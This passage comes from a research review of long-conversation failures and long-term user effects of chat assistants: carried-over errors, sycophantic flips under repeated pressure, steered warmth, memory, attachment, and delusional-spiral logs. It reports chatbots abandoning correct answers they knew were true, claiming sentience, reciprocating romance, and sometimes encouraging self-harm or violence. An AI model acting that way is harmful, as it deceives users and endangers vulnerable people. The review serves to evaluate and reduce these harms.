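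Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested the effect of earlier replies by rerunning the divided maths problems with each earlier reply replaced by a placeholder. Models recovered part of the lost accuracy. They then had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real ChatGPT conversations. Another model flagged 104 of its 729 replies (14.3%) for carrying over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked to replace one method of plotting data with another, and GPT-5.2 kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

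To check whether length caused the errors, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 of the errors they retested disappeared. This shows that the errors came from the content of the replies, but a model can't carry over a setting that has been removed, so the test is weak evidence on whether length causes other mistakes. The earlier replies also came from the ChatGPT models people used at the time, and GPT-5.2 might have written better ones.

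Distraction by earlier replies has the strongest experimental support, and it is compatible with the other two explanations. For example, a mismatch with the user makes the model's early guess more likely to be wrong, and that guess then stays in the context, where it can distract the model.

### Giving way under repeated pressure

A long conversation also gives a user more chances to argue a model out of a correct answer. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced two measures of this in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. "Turn of flip" is how long a model holds its position before first abandoning it, and "number of flips" is how often it changes position. A model that takes positions A, A, B, A, B first flips at turn three and flips three times in all. They tested 17 models over five turns. GPT-4o's average turn of flip was 4.67 in debates where the user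 merely repeated that they disagreed, but 1.23 when the user defended a stereotype.

Five-turn tests proved too short. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who answered each correction with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. They used 100 questions based on false beliefs, such as that traffic lights weigh waiting cars, and 100 based on stereotypes. They counted a model as giving way when it stated the false belief or stereotype as true.

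| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

In 2% to 8% of the false-belief cases, the model did not give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge and agreed with a human on 88 of 100 turns, so its own results should be read with some caution.

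These rates can only rise with the number of turns, because each conversation stops when the model first gives way, so they don't show that a model becomes easier to persuade as the conversation grows. Claude Sonnet 5 had given way on 70 of the 100 false beliefs by turn 15, but gave way on only four of the other 30 in the next ten turns. Its resistance probably depended more on the particular false belief than on the length of the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that 32,000 tokens of technical text did not make models more agreeable.

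When models with readable reasoning gave way, their reasoning usually still contained the correct position (50% to 89% of the analysed cases). DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, reasoned that agreeing about the traffic lights would be a lie, then agreed. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them.

A single flip rate is hard to interpret. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that how models ranked when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how they ranked when the user merely questioned the answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises the test by Hong and colleagues because its users never offer a good reason to change position, so a model that ignores all evidence would get a perfect score. A developer should therefore include conversations in which the user is right and has a sound argument, and check that the model changes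 its answer.

Safety behaviour can weaken in long conversations too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation went on. This matters most for people in distress or with delusional beliefs, who may talk to a chatbot for hours. A tester can send the same worrying message at the start of a new session and after a long ordinary conversation, then compare the replies.

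### Where personalisation could help or harm

An assistant that knows its user should have to guess less. If the woman going to Lisbon has said on earlier trips that a "relaxed" day means two sights and a long lunch, the assistant can plan for that from the first message.

The 24-point gain for GPT-5.2 is good evidence for rewriting users' requests, but not for tailoring the rewriting to a person, because the simulated users in the test had no individual habits to learn. Liu and colleagues describe their rewriting system as learning a user's habits of expression. It drew its rules from five past conversations for each kind of task, but some of those rules, such as collecting every number the user has given, would suit anyone.

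Memory could also make a wrong guess last longer. Suppose the assistant assumes that the family will hire a car, the woman doesn't notice, and the memory system saves "travels by car". If the conversation goes badly and she starts a new one, the assumption comes back with her profile, and now she can't see where it came from. Researchers have measured a related harm, described earlier, in which memory notes kept a user's misconception but lost the assistant's correction. That experiment covered users' mistakes, so the rates may differ for a model's own guesses.

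A developer can measure both effects in its own product. To measure the benefit, it could give real users the divided tasks and supply the assistant with their own profile, someone else's or none. To measure the harm, a tester could let the assistant make a wrong assumption, correct that assumption in half of the conversations, and then ask a related question in a new session with memory on or off.

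### Restating, restarting and asking first

The experiments by Laban and colleagues let us compare repeating a task in the same conversation with starting again. The scores below are GPT-4o's averages on code, database, maths and software-calling tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one new message | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 |
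| Pieces over several turns, then all restated at the end | 76.6 |
| Pieces over several turns, restating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Giving the same list of facts in a new conversation raised the score by a further 14 points, presumably because the old replies were no longer there. Restating also helped newer models. When Tack and colleagues reminded GPT-5.5 of the user's full current request at each turn, its accuracy on database queries after the task changed rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. In the document-search study, restating removed all of the loss for some search methods and part of it for others.

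A user who wants to start again can ask the assistant to list everything she has told it, then paste the list into a new session. She should check the list first, because a summary can carry over the assistant's mistakes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding an ordinary summary of the conversation barely helped GPT-4o-mini (53.6% to 54.7%) and made it worse at database queries. The woman's list should say that her mother uses a wheelchair and that they land late on Saturday. It should leave out the walking tour, which was the assistant's idea. If the product has memory, she should also check that it hasn't saved any wrong assumptions.

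Developers can do some of this automatically. Huang and colleagues kept users' messages in full but cut each earlier reply to one sentence, and the new replies were often as good as or better than those produced with the full history. The shortened context was about an eighth as long. Removing the earlier replies altogether lowered quality slightly, since people sometimes refer to them ("the second reference doesn't work"). A system should therefore be able to retrieve the original reply when a user mentions it.

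The assistant can also ask before it answers. Models that waited to answer scored higher in these studies, but nobody randomly assigned models to ask first, so this evidence is only suggestive. A string of questions would also annoy people who want a quick answer. A sensible rule is to ask when a missing detail would change most of the reply. For the Lisbon trip, one question about arrival times and walking would cover both details that upset the plan. If the user would rather not answer, the assistant can give a short outline with its assumptions at the top, so she can correct them before it writes the full itinerary.

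## Tracking attachment and dependence over weeks of use

Suppose a student who has just moved to a new city talks to an assistant every evening about her flatmates. She might rate it 90 out of 100 after the first conversation and 70 six weeks later because it repeats itself, yet feel restless on evenings when she can't use it. Her falling session ratings would not show that she wants the assistant more even though she likes it less.

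Psychologists call the pleasure of an activity "liking" and the urge to continue it "wanting". The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. Daily chatbot use alone is not evidence of addiction. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but not enough evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Developers should therefore track specific changes, such as sadness at stopping or less time with friends.

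Small influences may also add up. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same account and learns which explanations the person accepts. If the student had these conversations, a reviewer could approve every reply and miss that she had stopped speaking to her flatmates. The example is hypothetical, and repetition could equally give her the confidence to talk to them, so reviewers would need to follow her over time to find out which had happened.

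### Four weeks with warmer and colder models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, reports two trials with 3,534 adults in the UK. In one, 2,028 people were assigned to talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

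The researchers varied how far the model sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or showing a personal interest in the user. They did this by changing the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, a. From about 16,000 pairs of warm and distant replies, the researchers learned a second list, v, that shifts the model towards warmth. They then replaced a with

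a + λv

at one layer. A positive λ makes the model warmer, a negative λ makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. They used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. An instruction in the prompt would have been simpler, but users can undo one by asking the model to be friendlier, and in tests they could hardly shift the steered model.

Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a level of warmth, to personal topics or UK policy debates, and to a model with or without memory. They did not randomise people between the two trials, so differences between the one-session and four-week results are only correlational.

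In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people getting used to a colder manner. People never found the warm models significantly more helpful. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would overestimate how much users would prefer warmth later.

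Each week, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations had finished. Their ratings averaged six points higher with warm models than with cold ones. Ratings rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with warmer models. However, the final week drove this rise, and by then participants knew they were about to lose access. The trial therefore shows that warmth increased sadness at parting, but gives weaker evidence that sadness built up steadily. Participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed.

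Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a model at λ = 0.28, already near the peak. A test that compared only a very warm model with a very cold one would miss the peak.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Participants received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing extra for staying, but 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. This may reflect attachment, but participants did not say goodbye to warm models more often on average than to cold ones, because they also said goodbye to the coldest version fairly often.

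For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at stopping rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who also discussed personal topics. The term "dependency" overstates the evidence, because the classification used only the direction of each person's trends, not their size.

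After four weeks, people who used warm models had no better emotional health than those who used cold ones (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Social health did not differ significantly either. Immediately after a conversation, warm models improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. People assigned to personal topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did about as well as people who had a single session, so they may have missed a benefit of debating policy rather than been harmed by daily personal conversations.

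### What memory changed

The models with memory received summaries of earlier conversations and an instruction to use them. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, participants gave an average of 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. The table shows the separate effect of each random assignment in the four-week trial. Differences are in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

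| Outcome | Warm models compared with cold | Personal topics compared with political | Memory compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 | No detectable effect |
| Helpful | No detectable effect | −4.3 | No detectable effect |
| Seen as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
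| Emotional health | No detectable effect | −0.06 standard deviations | No detectable effect |

Memory did not make the AI more appealing, but it moved people slightly towards seeing it as a friend. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of warmth. Warm models also seemed more personalised to people whose model had no memory, so users may mistake warmth for personalisation. Memory also had no effect on closeness in DeepMind's five-day trial, which suggests that it matters less than repeated use. Both trials used summaries written over days or weeks, but years of detailed records might have a larger effect.

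The trial could not fully separate warmth from sycophancy. When Kirk and colleagues tested the steered model on standard questions, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. These settings were more extreme than those participants used, but the warm models in the trial probably also agreed with people more.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of agreement. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone, but one affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral. None remembered earlier conversations. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of these versions or to a group without an assigned AI. Over three weeks, people in the AI groups had 12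 conversations about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People in every group remained more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. People also felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic AI as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version.

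The group given the sycophantic AI was less satisfied with its real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70, but did not spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling easily understood by an AI makes human company seem less satisfying. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but they randomly assigned the AI's behaviour, not how understood people felt, so the explanation is less certain than the effect.

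The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, although the paper describes a shift "over time". Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the AI increased over the three weeks. The study compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI, so its results show the effect of constant agreement, not of using AI in general. Neither version had memory, so an assistant can affect how people see their relationships without personalisation.

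Letting users choose a style may not help much. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three unlabelled versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These users tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful.

### Assigned use and chosen use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

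People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, and it has several possible explanations. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or something else, such as a bad month at work, may have caused both. A company that finds its heaviest users are lonely cannot tell from its logs which explanation is correct.

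*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which it linked to less contact with people. The researchers did not control who used companions, so the companions may not have caused the lower well-being. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might see people less, feel worse and talk to a companion more.

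To measure the effect of AI use itself, researchers have to assign some people to go without it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving up AI for a time reduced ChatGPT users' loneliness and increased their social interaction, compared with a control group. Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they usually spent with AI. Participants knew they were taking a break, so some may have made an effort to see friends.

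This result does not contradict the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which everyone had a chatbot and the researchers compared versions. In a smaller trial with a different outcome, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. The effect of giving up AI may therefore depend on what people do instead.

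### When companion users get a new chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used companions on Replika or Character.AI. They gave participants a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1 to use once a week for a month. After each session, participants answered the same questions about the chatbot that they had answered about their own companion. The researchers report that participants' views of the chatbot and their companion began to converge in the third week, and that 16 of 22 measures converged during the study.

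The published averages support a weaker claim of convergence. On a seven-point scale, attachment to the new chatbot was 0.30 points below attachment to people's own companions after the first session, 0.79 below after the second and 0.24 below after the fourth. Most of the apparent convergence was therefore the gap narrowing again after it had widened at the second session. Relationship strength also counts as a converged measure, but it was still 0.81 points lower for the new chatbot at the end.

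By the fourth week only 84 participants remained, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The study also had no random assignment or comparison group. It suggests that people carry expectations from one chatbot to another, since their views of the companion they already used strongly predicted their views of the new one. A developer should ask new users about previous companions before attributing early attachment to its own product.

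### Chat logs from delusional spirals

The trials recruited from the general population, so they would probably miss rare, severe harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead examined 19 people whose conversations showed delusional thinking, such as a belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious AI. Participants came through a support group, referrals from journalists and a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

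The logs contained 391,562 messages. A language model labelled each one using 28 categories, including delusional statements, romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, averaged across users. They attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages.

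The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. In response to 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged the violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%.

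These logs cannot show how common delusional spirals are among chatbot users. Nineteen cases could come from a million users or a billion, and people had to recognise the harm and share their chats to be included. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, which is why every remaining user had delusions.

The logs also do not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Some users may already have had them, and the logs leave out most of what else happened in their lives. The study did not compare these users with heavy users who came to no harm, so flattery may be just as common in ordinary conversations. Romance may not have prolonged the conversations either, because someone who is already attached is likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer.

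The logs show responses that a chatbot should not give, whatever caused the user's state of mind. A developer can turn these into tests by having a simulated user gradually begin to claim that they have made a great discovery or are in a romance with the model, then checking whether the model agrees, claims to have feelings or suggests that the user speak to someone else.

### What to measure, and how often

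To find out how its assistant affects people like the student, a developer could run a 12-week trial of four versions, covering each combination of memory or no memory with the usual warm manner or a more restrained one. This would let the developer measure the effect of personalisation through memory separately from the effect of manner. Comparing these users with a fifth group, paid to avoid the assistant until the trial ends, would show the effect of using it at all.

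| What to measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Rating of the conversation | After one randomly chosen session a week |
| Wanting | Sadness at stopping, and wish to talk between sessions | Weekly |
| Use | Days, minutes and late-night sessions | Continuously, from logs |
| Human contact | Time with others, satisfaction with it, and whom the user asks for advice | At the start, then monthly |
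| Well-being | Established questionnaires on loneliness, mood and anxiety | At the start, monthly, and a month after the end |
| The assistant's behaviour | Sample of chats checked for undue agreement, claims of feelings and pressure to stay | Weekly |

The developer still needs questionnaires even with access to the chats. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that models give only weak approximations of a person's psychological state from text unless researchers validate them properly. They also note that people may talk differently when they know researchers are reading, so the developer should compare conversations in the trial with ordinary use.

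The developer can schedule a two-day pause midway through the tracking period, when nobody is about to lose the assistant for good. This avoids the final-week problem in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The developer can then ask people whether they missed the assistant and what they did instead. The student might say she was bored, or that she went to the cinema with a flatmate.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of 0.20 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for trial sizes, detecting a difference this large takes about 525 people on each side of a comparison. Since every user of the four versions counts in both comparisons, 1,050 people are enough to test both memory and manner. Testing whether memory has a stronger effect when the assistant is warm would take about four times as many.

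### People who leave

People who stop using the assistant should stay in the study. If the student stops using it in week five because it upsets her, her later answers are especially important. The developer should keep sending her the questionnaires and pay her to answer them whether or not she still uses the product.

Suppose 20 of 100 users become lonelier by ten points and the rest do not change. The true average increase is two points. If half of the lonelier users leave and nobody else does, the average increase among the remaining 90 is only 1.1 points, which makes the assistant look safer than it is.

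The main analysis should compare the groups as the developer assigned them, including people who barely used the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues did this, although 15.7% of people in their AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions. Their statistical method used whatever answers each person gave. It assumes that those answers account for any link between people's missing scores and their reasons for leaving, which may not hold if people leave because of a sudden crisis that no questionnaire recorded.

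Heavy dropout is harder to correct for. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 439 of 1,182 people (37.1%) answered the second survey. The researchers modelled who was likely to return and adjusted their results, but this adjustment depends on assumptions about people they could not observe. A developer can check how much dropout affects its own results by recalculating them as if everyone who left had become lonelier, and then as if none of them had. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the trial is inconclusive.

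### Signs that should trigger a change

The developer should decide before the trial which results would make it change the product. One reasonable rule is to restrict a version if its users end up lonelier or with less human contact than users assigned to another version. If users become sadder about stopping but enjoy using the version less, the developer should investigate but not automatically withdraw it, since this combination can have innocent causes.

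Checking for significant differences every week would raise the risk of false alarms. If the versions have identical effects, 12 independent checks at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Three planned checks, at weeks four, eight and 12, with a threshold of 1.7% each, would keep the overall chance to about 5%.

Some signs in individual conversations need a response before the next planned check. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes companion users who turned to the AI more and more for reassurance, including one who felt sad about confiding in it because there seemed to be nobody else. If the student wrote something similar, the assistant could encourage her to contact a friend and avoid presenting itself as a substitute. Thoughts of suicide or violence, or a belief that the assistant is giving her a secret mission, require an immediate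 safety response. California law already requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, but a telephone number alone may not be enough, since many of the people studied by Moore and colleagues went through repeated crises while using chatbots.

Automatic detection needs human review. Moore and colleagues read all 133 messages that their software had flagged for violent thoughts, and only 82 (62%) expressed them. False alarms are a bigger problem when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 users are in serious trouble, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 90 people correctly and 4,995 by mistake. The developer should use such a tool to choose which chats a trained person reviews, not to diagnose anyone, and should do so with users' knowledge and strict limits on access.

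### Withdrawing a feature people are attached to

Even a justified change can hurt users. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and later announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o as a companion and its successors as cold, and OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes people who compared the change to losing a friend. Others objected that they had never agreed to start again with what felt like a stranger. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users of AI companions also grieve after a personality update.

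These accounts describe people's reactions but do not compare ways of withdrawing a feature, so the following steps are proposals. If the feature is encouraging self-harm or delusions, the developer should disable it at once and offer affected users human support. Otherwise, the developer should give users several weeks' notice, explain the reason and let them save their conversations. Users should be able to try the new version while the old one is still available. The developer can transfer practical facts, such as the student's exam dates, without carrying over a persona that claims to love her.

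The company should make the announcement itself, in plain language. If the old model delivered the news, its messages might include pleas to stay or claims of fear. Several people studied by Moore and colleagues believed their chatbot was conscious and feared the company would erase it. One had violent thoughts about the company he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. Staff should therefore be ready to respond to both distress and threats.

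An optional last conversation may help some people. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for most versions. A developer could therefore make the parting worse by abruptly making the old model cold before removing it. It could instead randomly assign willing users to switch immediately or gradually over four weeks, then compare their loneliness and contact with other people a month later.
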